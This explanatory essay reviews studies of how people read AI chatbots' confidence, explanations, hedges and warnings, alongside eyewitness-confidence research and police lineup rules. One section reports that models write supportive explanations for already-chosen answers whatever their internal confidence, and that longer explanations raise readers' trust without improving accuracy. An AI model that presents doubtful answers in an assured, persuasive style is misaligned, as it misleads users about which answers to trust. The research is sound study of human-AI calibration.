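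All of these studies measured the reasoning that comes before an answer. Many chatbots hide or summarize that reasoning, so readers mostly see the finished explanation, and a longer explanation has the opposite effect on them.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues ran two experiments with 301 people in the United States. They compared how well AI models' internal confidence predicted whether their answers were correct with how well people could judge this from the text. They used 350 multiple-choice questions for each of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, in ten subjects such as high school physics and world history, and 336 short-answer trivia questions for GPT-4o mini.

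The researchers first recorded each model's answer and its internal confidence, then asked the model to explain the answer. In the first experiment, 122 participants each read 40 questions with these ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, they then gave their own answer.

Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, the calibration error of their estimates was about 0.29 whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. The table shows how well the models' internal confidence and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

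| Model | Answers right | AUROC, internal confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers scored only slightly above the 0.50 expected from guessing, while the models' internal confidence scored much higher. The models therefore had useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it did not reach readers.

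The evidence that readers couldn't tell good answers from bad is stronger than the evidence that they trusted the models too much. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the range of model confidence about evenly, so their selection had a larger share of low-confidence questions than the full tests. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions without misreading any explanation. But the selection can't explain why readers did so much worse than the model's own probabilities at ranking the same answers.

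The way the models produced their explanations probably made the readers' task harder. The researchers asked each model to explain an answer it had already chosen, so the model argued for that answer whether it had given it a probability of 0.95 or 0.40. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in ordinary use, because once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. They also suggest that training on human preferences contributes, since people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations.

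### Longer explanations and different wording

In the second experiment, 179 new participants read answers that varied in stated confidence and in the length of the explanation. The model wrote that it was "sure," "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Without an explanation, participants saw only a sentence of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

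Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement. An extra 80 words could make a reader more certain, but the added text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis moderately favored no real difference.

The wording had a strong effect in the expected direction. But the researchers had assigned it without regard to the model's internal confidence, so "I am sure" was as likely to accompany a guess as a well-supported answer. This probably explains why participants told right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than in the first experiment, where the wording was the model's own.

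To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reused these ratings. They set two thresholds and kept only the ratings where the wording fit:

- "not sure" when internal confidence was at or below the lower threshold
- "somewhat sure" when it was between the two
- "sure" when it was above the upper one

In the ratings that remained, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement was clear for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and smaller for PaLM 2. Readers can evidently use a statement of doubt when an answer includes one and it is informative.

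This was a simulation, however, and no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Everyone saw a mixture of matched and mismatched statements, and someone who had learned over several weeks that "not sure" was a reliable warning might respond to it more strongly. The matching also did not improve participants' own answers. They could better recognize a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to correct it. In real life they could have looked it up, which the experiment did not allow for.

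Asking a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors into its explanation. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When told to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Producing hedges this way would give readers a better sense of how likely an answer is to be right, but it would also give them some false physics.

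Companies have since replaced all three models, and there does not seem to be a published replication on current ones. Newer models answer many more of these questions correctly, so readers would probably overestimate them less, because there is less room to. It is unclear whether readers would be better at spotting the remaining errors. They would need some sign of doubt in the text, and newer models don't always provide one. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a narrow test in which models guessed who wrote an answer. For five of six leading models, stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether the guess was correct.

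### Identical behavior from a person and a machine

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) tested how much confidence people attribute to a machine just because it is a machine, without an explanation to interpret. Participants watched another person or a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the decision-maker had seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices and response times in the same way, from the behavior of people who had done the task earlier.

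Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. Their ratings were otherwise sensible. They were higher when a choice was right, when it was fast, and when the pattern was easy to see and the decision-maker had found it. Slower responses lowered the robot's ratings about a quarter more than the person's. People therefore took a machine's delay as a sign of doubt at least as readily as a person's, although delay in many real systems does not indicate doubt.

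The difference persisted in several variations. It was 64 versus 52 when both decision-makers responded with machine-like speed and regularity, and 57 versus 48 when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine a "computer algorithm." On a general knowledge task, choosing which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, the difference shrank to 63 versus 59. In the first experiment, the difference narrowed as participants watched but did not disappear.

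When the task was more subjective, judging which emotion a face displayed, participants' ratings of the algorithm and the person did not differ significantly overall. But those who had watched the person first rated the algorithm slightly higher, and those who had watched the algorithm first rated the person higher. Some said afterwards that the other people's choices had surprised them, so seeing human mistakes may have made the algorithm look better by comparison.

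Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be better at detecting images than at reading emotions, and that they judge a machine's confidence by how well they expect it to perform. To test this, they showed participants one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. Both algorithms then performed equally well, at about 65%, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident, by 59 to 55.

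This is good evidence that beliefs about accuracy affect perceived confidence, because the researchers controlled the beliefs. But those beliefs may not be the whole explanation. A 25-point difference in past accuracy raised perceived confidence by only 4 points, while calling the decision-maker a robot or an algorithm raised it by 9 to 12 points in the same kind of task. Either participants assumed that machines were far better than people at spotting patterns, or they also expected machines to be confident for some other reason. Colombatto and Fleming think both influences probably play a part.

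In another experiment, participants chose between two options, then could change their answer after seeing advice from a person or an algorithm. When the advice disagreed with their choice, the odds that they switched were about four times as high if it came from an algorithm. Both kinds of advice were equally accurate, so participants should have treated them equally. But the advice was also about as accurate as the participants' own choices, so when the two disagreed, each was right about half the time. Switching more often for the algorithm was inconsistent, but it wouldn't have reduced participants' accuracy much.

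The seven experiments had between 52 and 113 participants each. The machines in them only chose between options, with no explanation or tone, unlike a chatbot. That makes the results easier to interpret, since only the label could have caused the difference, but the experiments don't show how much the label matters when people also have a page of text to read. The researchers designed most of the experiments in 2022 and 2023, before many people had much experience of chatbots and their mistakes.

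### Asking for advice and using it

Readers' opinion of their own abilities may matter as much as their opinion of the AI. In Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 200 people in the United States planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could then ask for a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance and use as much of it as they liked. The most complete plan for each event earned $10.

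Participants asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time. The odds of asking were about five times higher with each standard deviation increase in confidence in the AI, and about five times lower with each standard deviation increase in self-confidence. Both ratings also predicted, less strongly, how closely people's plans resembled the AI's after they asked for it. More than half of the plans written after asking were over 80% similar to the AI's text on a standard similarity measure. The screen told participants that the system could make mistakes and suggested checking important information.

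The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. Participants who declined the AI's advice included that step in 30% of their plans, compared with 15% for participants who asked for the advice. This comparison could be misleading, because the people who declined may have been better planners.

A second study, with 300 people, addressed this by giving a randomly chosen half of them the AI's plan for two of the events. This time the plans lacked three steps. People with the AI's plan included 18% of the missing steps, and people without it included 25%. Seeing a plan that looked complete therefore made people somewhat less likely to think of the missing steps. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that participants did not check the text thoroughly. This is plausible, but they measured only what people wrote, not whether they tried to check.

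The AI's help was still useful overall. In the second study, when participants had the AI's plan, their own plans contained 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% when they didn't. GPT-4 both wrote the advice and scored the plans, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the difference. Copying most of the text was a sensible choice for someone who wanted a good plan or the $10.

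In both studies, people who trusted the AI less before the task were no more likely to include the missing steps. In the second study, people who were more confident in themselves included more of them, with or without the AI's plan. Knowing something about organizing events apparently helped more than distrusting the AI.

Receiving the plan also raised people's confidence in the AI's information by about a quarter of a standard deviation, even though the information had gaps. Colombatto and colleagues say it raised participants' confidence in themselves too, but the evidence for this is weaker. On average, the plan made no difference to self-confidence. The results suggest that people who started out unsure of themselves ended up somewhat surer than they would have been without the plan, while people who started out very sure ended up less so. Neither kind of confidence was higher when participants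 went on to plan another event alone.

The studies disagree about whether AI help makes people worse at judging their own work. Among participants who took the advice in the first study, the more self-confident wrote slightly less complete plans. In the second, which assigned advice at random, the advice did not significantly change the link between self-confidence and completeness. Cheatle and Banks (2026) report in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* that handing mental work to an AI impairs people's calibration.

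### Too much weight, or nothing better to go on

Judged by the same standard as jurors, Steyvers and colleagues' participants gave too much weight to length, which should have had no weight. Colombatto and Fleming's participants gave too much weight to the label "robot," at least as a guide to the quality of choices, because they could see that the robot's choices were no better than a person's.

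Most of the readers' difficulty in spotting errors seems to have come from a lack of useful information. They could not see the model's internal confidence, knew little about most of the subjects, and were not allowed to look anything up. They had only the text to judge by, and its arguments for right and wrong answers were much alike. When the text did contain a meaningful statement of doubt, they used it. Mock jurors have often done worse, remembering the details that should have made them doubt a witness but not applying them.

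If users were ignoring good information, the developer would have to teach them to use it, but if they have none, a reliable signal would help more than another general warning. Shorter explanations might also reduce unearned trust, though they would make it harder for an expert to check the reasoning.

*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) argues that people often want a reason to stop thinking, and that a fluent answer that agrees with them provides one. Its example is a friend of the author who writes emails in Hebrew, has a chatbot translate them into Thai, and sends them without being able to read the result. The fluent output makes checking feel almost unnecessary, and the friend would rather not check anyway. The article reviews other research and doesn't test the claim, but if it is right, some users would ignore even a reliable warning when it was inconvenient.

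### When the model is usually right

The friend might reply that the translations are nearly always good, and that he has better things to do than check them. This is a strong argument. When people overruled GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, they were right 33% of the time and the models were right 39% of the time, even though the models got only about half of their multiple-choice questions right overall. With a much more accurate model, a person who knows little about a subject and can't check the answer should usually accept it.

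Knowing that a model is usually right doesn't help users find its errors. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and writes every answer in the same assured style. A user who thinks each answer has a 95% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated. But if they have time to check only 100 answers, they can only choose at random, and on average they will find five of the 50 errors.

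Now suppose the model marks 100 of its answers as doubtful, and 30 of those are wrong. Its accuracy is the same, but checking the marked answers finds 30 errors instead of five. The marks also show when checking is worth the trouble:

checking pays if: cost of an error > cost of checking ÷ chance of an error

Without marks, a user should check an answer only if an error would be more than 20 times as bad as having to check. With marks, the threshold is about 3 times for a marked answer and 45 times for an unmarked one, because only 20 of the 900 unmarked answers are wrong. Someone planning to take the last ropeway down a mountain should check in every case, since looking up the timetable takes a minute. For a question about an actor's age, the unmarked answer is good enough. Moore similarly says that at work, people who can't tell when a model needs backup must either watch it constantly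 or stop using it.

Users learn to recognize wrong answers slowly from experience. A user who asks 20 questions a day and checks two of the answers will find an error about once every ten days if the model is right 95% of the time, and about once every 50 days if it is right 99% of the time. Between errors, every answer the user checks is correct and written in the same style as the wrong ones, so the user has good reason to trust the model more and gets no practice in recognizing its mistakes.

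## Uncertainty in words, in numbers and on the screen

A chatbot could mark doubtful answers with a phrase such as "I think," a percentage, or a label on the screen. Police face a similar choice when they record how sure a witness is, and they usually use words.

In 1999 the US Department of Justice advised investigators to have witnesses state their certainty in their own words, and the National Research Council repeated the advice in 2014. Greenspan and Loftus (2024), in *Interpreting eyewitness confidence*, mention that prosecutors prefer words, which is a less neutral reason for the practice. A witness who says "90%" instead of "I'm quite sure" gives the defense a reason to talk about reasonable doubt. A 2020 review for the American Psychology-Law Society instead recommended a fixed scale of either words or numbers.

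When Greenspan and Loftus had 146 people imagine identifying a robber, 69% preferred to state their confidence as a number, 25% preferred their own words and 6% preferred a fixed scale of phrases. *Prior knowledge influences interpretations of eyewitness confidence statements* (Grabman and Dodson, 2018) reports that 275 of 342 participants in another study used only words to describe their confidence across twelve lineups, but the researchers had asked them to answer in their own words.

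### What readers take a phrase to mean

Greenspan and Loftus gave people statements that witnesses had supposedly made and asked them to convert each one into a percentage. The table shows some of the answers from 66 participants.

| "I am ..." | Average reading | Standard deviation | Readers who put it at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| completely certain | 89% | 16 points | 77% |
| very certain | 81% | 12 points | 59% |
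| quite certain | 71% | 15 points | 35% |
| fairly certain | 57% | 19 points | 12% |
| slightly certain | 44% | 21 points | 5% |
| not at all certain | 21% | 27 points | 2% |

The averages fall in the expected order, so people broadly agree about which phrases are stronger, but they disagree about how strong each one is. Almost a quarter put "completely certain" below 80%. People disagreed even more about the doubtful phrases, which is unfortunate because a witness's hesitation is easier to interpret than her certainty when the lineup may have been unfair.

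Some of the spread probably comes from careless participants. In another of the experiments, 14% of readers rated "completely uncertain" as 100% certainty. They may have misread the phrase, or taken it as a very firm statement of doubt.

A fixed scale of phrases doesn't solve the problem. Readers put "very confident" at 86% when they thought the witness had chosen the words freely, but at 78% when it was the second-highest of five options. They presumably noticed that she could have chosen "extremely confident" and hadn't. An officer who writes down the phrase without the scale loses that information.

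Even "high confidence" has no agreed meaning. In *Laypeople's interpretations of 'high confidence'*, Pennekamp and Mansour (2025) asked people what percentage the phrase meant for a lineup decision, and the best estimates peaked at about 91%. Greenspan and Loftus counted 80% or above as high.

Readers also let other facts about the case change what they think a witness meant. Grabman and Dodson had 181 people read witnesses' statements as if they were police officers. The participants took moderately confident statements, such as "I am pretty sure," to mean 66% certainty if the witness had picked the police's suspect, 56% if the police had no particular suspect, and 49% if the witness had picked someone other than the suspect. The witness didn't know whom the police suspected, so their suspicions could not have affected what she meant.

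The materials paired each situation with a slightly different phrase ("pretty certain," "fairly confident" and "pretty sure"), which could explain part of the gap. But knowing who the suspect was still influenced readers in a later experiment, in which the witness gave a percentage. The researchers also excluded 175 people, almost half of the total, for failing comprehension checks, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

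A double-blind lineup can't prevent this error, because the prosecutor and the jury will learn later whom the police suspected. If the police keep the witness's exact words, someone who doesn't know who the suspect was can at least read them again.

Witnesses also differ in what they mean. Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton, in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, studied witnesses who had described their confidence in words and then given a number. In the largest set of statements, many witnesses had used the same words for different numbers, so even a perfect reader could have sorted only 85% of the statements correctly into low, medium and high confidence. *Confidence lexicon* (2026) also reports that witnesses vary considerably in what they mean by the same phrase.

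### When a reason makes a witness less believable

In 2015 Dodson and Dobolyi showed people twelve lineups, each with a witness's choice and a statement of confidence such as "I am very certain." Some participants saw only that statement. Others also saw a reason, which either referred to a visible feature ("I remember his hair") or was something nobody else could check ("He looks like a friend of mine"). Participants then converted the witness's confidence into a percentage. The uncheckable reason made little difference, but participants gave lower percentages when the witness mentioned a visible feature. Dodson and Dobolyi call this the featural justification effect.

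In *Judging guilt and accuracy*, Dodson and Dobolyi (2017) asked 300 people how likely the person a witness had chosen was to be guilty, on a scale from 50% to 100%. For highly confident witnesses, the average rating was 79% when the witness gave no reason, 82% when the reason couldn't be checked and 69% when the reason was a facial feature. For moderately confident witnesses, the reasons made little difference.

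The researchers had thought that people were misunderstanding how sure the witness was, and had recommended that police ask witnesses for a number instead. To test this, they had some witnesses say "I am 100% certain," which is hard to misunderstand. Mentioning a feature lowered ratings of guilt by about as much as it did when the witness expressed her confidence without a number. Readers must therefore have doubted the witness, however sure she said she was. In a further experiment, readers estimated that witnesses who were 100% sure were right 87% of the time when they gave no reason and 64% of the time when they cited a facial feature.

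Dodson and Dobolyi propose that readers look at the nose or chin the witness mentioned, see that it is nothing special, and conclude that it can't have helped the witness much. Their last experiment supports this. Witnesses who mentioned a feature seemed 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate when participants saw no photographs than when participants could see the face or the lineup.

This reaction may be unfair to witnesses. In a fair lineup nobody's nose should stand out, so readers may be penalizing a witness because the police chose good fillers. Dodson and Dobolyi also cite evidence that people recognize faces more accurately when they remember a specific feature. But they paired statements with faces at random, so their experiments can't show whether real witnesses who mention a feature are more or less reliable. The question matters because about 30% of witnesses in a study of 183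 real cases referred to a physical feature.

By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues' readers trusted a chatbot's answer more when its explanation was longer. They mostly knew too little to check the explanations, whereas anyone can check a remark about a nose by looking at the face. Perhaps a reason lowers trust mainly when readers can examine it and find it weak, though two such different experiments can't establish that.

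### Whether words or numbers work better

Readers disagree about what confidence words mean, but words seem to be about as good a guide to accuracy as numbers. Arndorfer and Charman (2022), in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method*, had 634 people view 16 lineups each and state their confidence on a numerical scale, on a scale of phrases or in their own words. The link between confidence and accuracy was the same for all three.

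Tekin, Lin and Roediger (2018), in *The relationship between confidence and accuracy*, found that adding numbers to a scale of phrases made no difference. High-confidence identifications were 94% correct for an easy lineup and 87% for a hard one. The numbers were only labels, as in "3-very sure," so the experiment didn't test whether percentages would help.

Verbal statements of confidence may contain information that numeric ratings don't. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between numeric confidence ratings and verbal confidence statements*, used machine learning to predict eyewitness accuracy from both. Each contributed some information that the other lacked, so the researchers recommend that police collect both.

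Greenspan and colleagues suggest that vagueness is part of this extra information. They trained a language model to sort witnesses' statements into low, medium and high confidence. Its categories matched the witnesses' own numerical ratings for 71% of 4,541 statements and predicted accuracy almost as well as the ratings did. Highly confident witnesses were less often right when their words were harder to classify. But all of these witnesses had chosen someone from a lineup that contained the offender, so the study doesn't show how well their words would separate guilty suspects from innocent ones.

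*In your own words, how certain are you?* (Kenchel, Greenspan and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback distorted witnesses' confidence whether they expressed it in words, numbers or both.

The meta-analysis by Slane and Dodson found that witnesses were equally persuasive to mock jurors whether they expressed their confidence in words or numbers. Dodson and Dobolyi found one exception, in which "80% confident" was more persuasive than phrases such as "fairly confident," by about half a point on a six-point scale. Ratings of guilt were almost identical for "absolutely certain" and "100% certain." The 80% figure may simply have expressed more confidence than the phrases did. Greenspan and Loftus's readers put "fairly certain" at 57% and "moderately confident" at 62%, so a witness who means 80% and says "fairly confident" will probably sound less sure than she is.

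### Models' phrases and people's phrases

A language model learns words like "likely" from human writing, but it may use them for different probabilities than people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the meanings people gave to 115 such phrases in earlier studies, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. They then had models answer questions using phrases from a list, and worked out what score each phrase would need for the scores to predict which answers were right.

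To do this, they gave every phrase an adjustable score between 0 and 1. The confidence of an answer, c, is the average score of the phrases in it, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then has a penalty:

penalty = −z × log(c) − (1 − z) × log(1 − c)

The penalty is small when a right answer has a high score or a wrong answer has a low one. A program adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty while keeping the scores of similar phrases close together. The table compares some of the resulting scores for GPT-4o on science questions with the meanings people gave the phrases.

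| Phrase | Score fitted to GPT-4o | People's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| sure | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

People take "very likely" to express much more confidence than "I think," but GPT-4o's answers were less often correct when they used "very likely." Someone who relied on the ordinary meaning of these phrases to decide which answers to check would sometimes have checked the more reliable answers and skipped the less reliable ones.

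The scores are not accuracy rates. If every answer contained exactly one phrase and the program treated each phrase separately, the best score for "very likely" would be the share of answers with that phrase that were right. But an answer can contain several phrases, and the program moves the scores of similar phrases closer together. Rare phrases also have unreliable scores. So the 0.36 for "very likely" doesn't mean that GPT-4o was right 36% of the time when it used the phrase, and the 0.00 for "likely" doesn't mean it was always wrong.

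The meanings people give these phrases still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school math, where the AUROC was 0.41, so stronger phrases went with wrong answers slightly more often than with right ones. Fitting the scores raised that AUROC to about 0.6. Even with fitted scores, the AUROC on the science questions was only 0.70, so some of the problem is that the phrases don't contain much information however people read them. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may use these phrases differently.

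### Readers in seven languages

The human meanings that Duan and colleagues compiled may not apply to other languages. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, researchers had GPT-5 mini write correct answers with varying degrees of doubt in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. Seven to ten native speakers of each language read 80 of these answers and estimated the lowest and highest confidence the AI might have in each.

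The average range was 39% to 61% in English, 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi readers saw more confidence in the most doubtful answers than other readers did, while Japanese readers saw less in the most certain ones. The languages differed least on moderately confident answers. A developer who measures how English speakers interpret a chatbot's warnings therefore can't assume that a translation will work as well, especially for the strongest warnings.

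Both the phrases and the readers differed between languages, so GPT-5 mini may have written firmer expressions of doubt in Italian than in English. With at most ten readers per language, one or two unusual people could also affect the averages. The researchers excluded readers who gave very low figures to confident answers or very high figures to doubtful ones. This removed careless participants but may also have removed some of the disagreement the study was meant to measure.

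On average, English readers put 23 points between the lowest and highest confidence the AI might have, so people evidently don't expect a hedge to mean an exact percentage.

### One phrase, three percentages

Suppose a chatbot writes "very likely" in 100 answers. Three percentages matter here. The second comes from the table above, and the other two are invented.

| | Percentage |
|---|---|
| Speaker's meaning: the model's average internal confidence in those answers | 70% |
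| Reader's meaning: the probability that people understand by "very likely" | 85% |
| Actual accuracy: the share of those answers that are right | 60% |

The reader overestimates the answers' accuracy by 25 points, 10 because the model is overconfident and 15 because it uses "very likely" for a lower probability than the reader does. Better calibration of the model's internal confidence would not help the reader if the model still wrote "very likely" in the same 100 answers.

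The developer could instead choose a phrase that people understand as about 60%. The closest in Duan and colleagues' list is "reasonable to assume", at 60.5%. This works whatever the model's internal confidence, as long as the developer knows how often such answers are right. Liu and Cohan found that the meaning of a model's hedges can shift from one kind of question to another, so the developer would have to measure accuracy separately for different subjects.

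In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) automate this process. Their system estimates how confident an answer will sound, adjusts that figure to match how often similar-sounding answers have been right, and finds hedges that express the adjusted figure. A language model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. This improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions the system was trained on. But language models also stood in for human readers, and since models and people can interpret a phrase differently, the system needs testing on people.

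Even a well-chosen phrase will mislead some readers. If interpretations of "reasonable to assume" have a standard deviation of 15 points, as "quite certain" did for witnesses, roughly a third of readers will be more than 15 points from the average. A percentage would reduce this spread. A detective can't choose a witness's phrase, but he can ask what percentage she means, which at least makes her meaning clear.

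### Experiments with users

Steyvers and colleagues showed that people's trust follows a chatbot's wording, even when the wording is unrelated to accuracy. To study how hedges affect people's own answers, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often, had less confidence in its answers and answered more questions correctly. This seems to be because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, although they still followed some.

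Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Duan and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that exact phrasing affects how far people rely on an answer. That is plausible, but a significant effect for one wording and not the other doesn't prove that their effects differ. "I'm not sure" may also sound more doubtful than "it's not clear," whoever is speaking.

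In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested confidence labels instead of sentences. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles. After each answer, they saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, which was better than the 26% people got right alone in a pilot study.

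The researchers called a confidence label calibrated if it was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated in the reverse cases. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated ones.

The table shows how people responded to each label. The second column covers people who were right before they saw a wrong suggestion, and compares how often they switched to it with how often they kept their answer. The third covers people who were wrong before they saw a right suggestion, and compares how often they rejected it with how often they accepted it. In both columns, a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right decision. The last column is a rating from 1 to 4.

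| Label | Giving up a right answer | Rejecting right advice | How useful the advice seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

High confidence made people more likely to give up a right answer, but most still kept it. Low confidence had a larger effect, since people who were wrong usually rejected the right answer when the AI showed low confidence in it. Rejecting a low-confidence suggestion can be a mistake even if the label is accurate, because a suggestion with a 40% chance of being right is still better than one's own answer with a 26% chance.

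Fregosi and colleagues say these results show the value of calibrated confidence scores, but they use "calibrated" in an unusual sense. Even a system that is calibrated in the usual sense will sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence. In this experiment, every participant used the same system, whose labels pointed the right way on eight puzzles and the wrong way on seven. The results show the effect of a helpful or misleading label on a particular question. They also show that people kept following labels that were hardly better than chance.

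The two sets of labels also appeared on different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Because every suggestion had a label, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without labels.

### Three objections to showing uncertainty

Fregosi and colleagues' results support the complaint that hedges make people distrust correct answers. Whether hedging is still worthwhile depends on what people do with a doubtful answer. In the earlier example, a model marks 100 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and 30 of those 100 are wrong. A user who throws away all the marked answers avoids 30 errors but loses 70 correct answers, which makes sense only if an error does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A user who checks them instead loses only the time it takes. So putting a source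 or a way to check the answer beside the hedge would probably help.

Developers also have a commercial reason to worry about this objection. Participants rated advice as considerably more useful when its label showed high confidence than when it showed low confidence, but only slightly more useful when the label was calibrated than when it was not (2.21 against 2.09). A company that relied on such ratings would conclude that its chatbot should sound sure, but would learn little about whether its confidence was justified.

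Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight. But anyone who took the exaggerated figures literally would misjudge which answers to check, and exaggeration could do harm in a subject where the AI was worse than its users.

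Another objection is that people will stop noticing hedges if they appear everywhere. Even a reader who never tires of them would learn little from them. If a model is right 95% of the time, and hedges 95% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, a hedged answer still has a just under 95% chance of being right, so the hedge gives the reader almost no information. Hedging everything would also remove the distinction that models make most reliably, between hedging and not hedging. This is a reason to hedge selectively rather than to stop hedging.

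One objection to numbers is that they can suggest false precision. "83%" looks like a measurement, yet Meyer and colleagues could move some answers across an 80% threshold just by rewording the request for confidence. Fregosi and colleagues avoided percentages partly because people interpret them differently, noting that one study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. But people also interpret words differently, and words are vaguer. A rounded figure with an explanation, such as "about 8 in 10 answers like this one have been right," would imply less precision than "83%" and be clearer than "probably," though a developer could honestly use it only after counting how often such answers were right.

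### A warning that never changes

Many chatbots display a fixed warning that AI can make mistakes. The warning is true, but it appears equally with right and wrong answers, so its likelihood ratio is 1. It therefore can't help users decide which answers to check when they don't have time to check them all.

A fixed warning could still help someone who trusts the chatbot too much in general. If a new user assumes 99% of its answers are right when the true figure is 90%, the warning might bring their estimate closer to the truth. New Jersey's jury instructions had a similar effect, making jurors more skeptical but no more discerning.

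The evidence on fixed warnings is indirect. Participants in Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch's event-planning study copied heavily from the AI despite a fixed warning on the screen, but they all saw the warning, so they might have copied even more without it. Fregosi and colleagues varied the labels but had no group with a fixed warning, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of one either.

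A direct test would give people the same answers with no warning, a fixed warning, or a warning that varied with the model's measured accuracy. It would need to measure separately how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones, because a fall in overall trust could hide a failure to catch errors. It would also need to last for weeks, since people may read a fixed warning on the first day and ignore it by the tenth. They may also need time to learn whether a varying warning is reliable.

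The test should include subjects on which the varying warning works badly. When a warning appears on only some answers, people may assume they needn't check the rest. If the chatbot fails to flag its errors in some subject, those errors could be more dangerous than they would have been under a fixed warning, which never implies that a particular answer is safe.

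## Lineup rules for confidence and their counterparts for AI

A chatbot's warning can vary usefully only if someone has collected the model's confidence consistently and checked it against the correct answers. Police can rarely check a witness's confidence this way, because they seldom know for certain who is guilty. But official bodies have been writing rules for collecting witnesses' confidence since 1999, and some of those rules have close counterparts for AI.

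### What the official rules require

*Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a report on eyewitnesses by the US National Research Council, recommends that officers ask a witness how sure she is when she first identifies someone. They should write down her exact words, give her no feedback and film the whole procedure. The council acknowledged that filming costs money and that some witnesses object to it, but considered a permanent record necessary.

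The council also advised judges that whenever a witness identifies the defendant in court, jurors should hear how police conducted any earlier identification and how confident the witness was at the time. It thought a courtroom identification could sway jurors in ways that cross-examination, expert testimony and jury instructions can't effectively counter. It also wanted judges to ask about the lineup before trial, even if neither side objects, partly because police who expect those questions have a reason to keep good records.

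In January 2017 Sally Yates, then the deputy attorney general, sent federal agencies and prosecutors procedures for photo lineups. Her memorandum, *Eyewitness Identification* (2017), is more detailed than the council's report. Under these procedures, a lineup should have at least five fillers. If the suspect has a distinctive scar or tattoo, officers should give the fillers a similar one or black out that area on every photograph. They should record the session or write down the witness's words almost verbatim, and also note roughly how long the witness took.

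Under the memorandum, an officer who hears a vague answer, such as "I think it's #4," should repeat the witness's words and ask what she means. Her clarification may sound firmer than her first answer. Jennifer Thompson went from "think" to "positive" after a detective did something similar. The memorandum's question is more open than "are you sure?", and an officer who doesn't know which photograph shows the suspect can't steer the witness toward him. Even so, the record should keep her first words separate from her clarification.

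The memorandum gives defendants no enforceable rights, and an identification may still be admissible even if the lineup broke the rules. Yates told prosecutors to consider any problems with the lineup when assessing the strength of a case.

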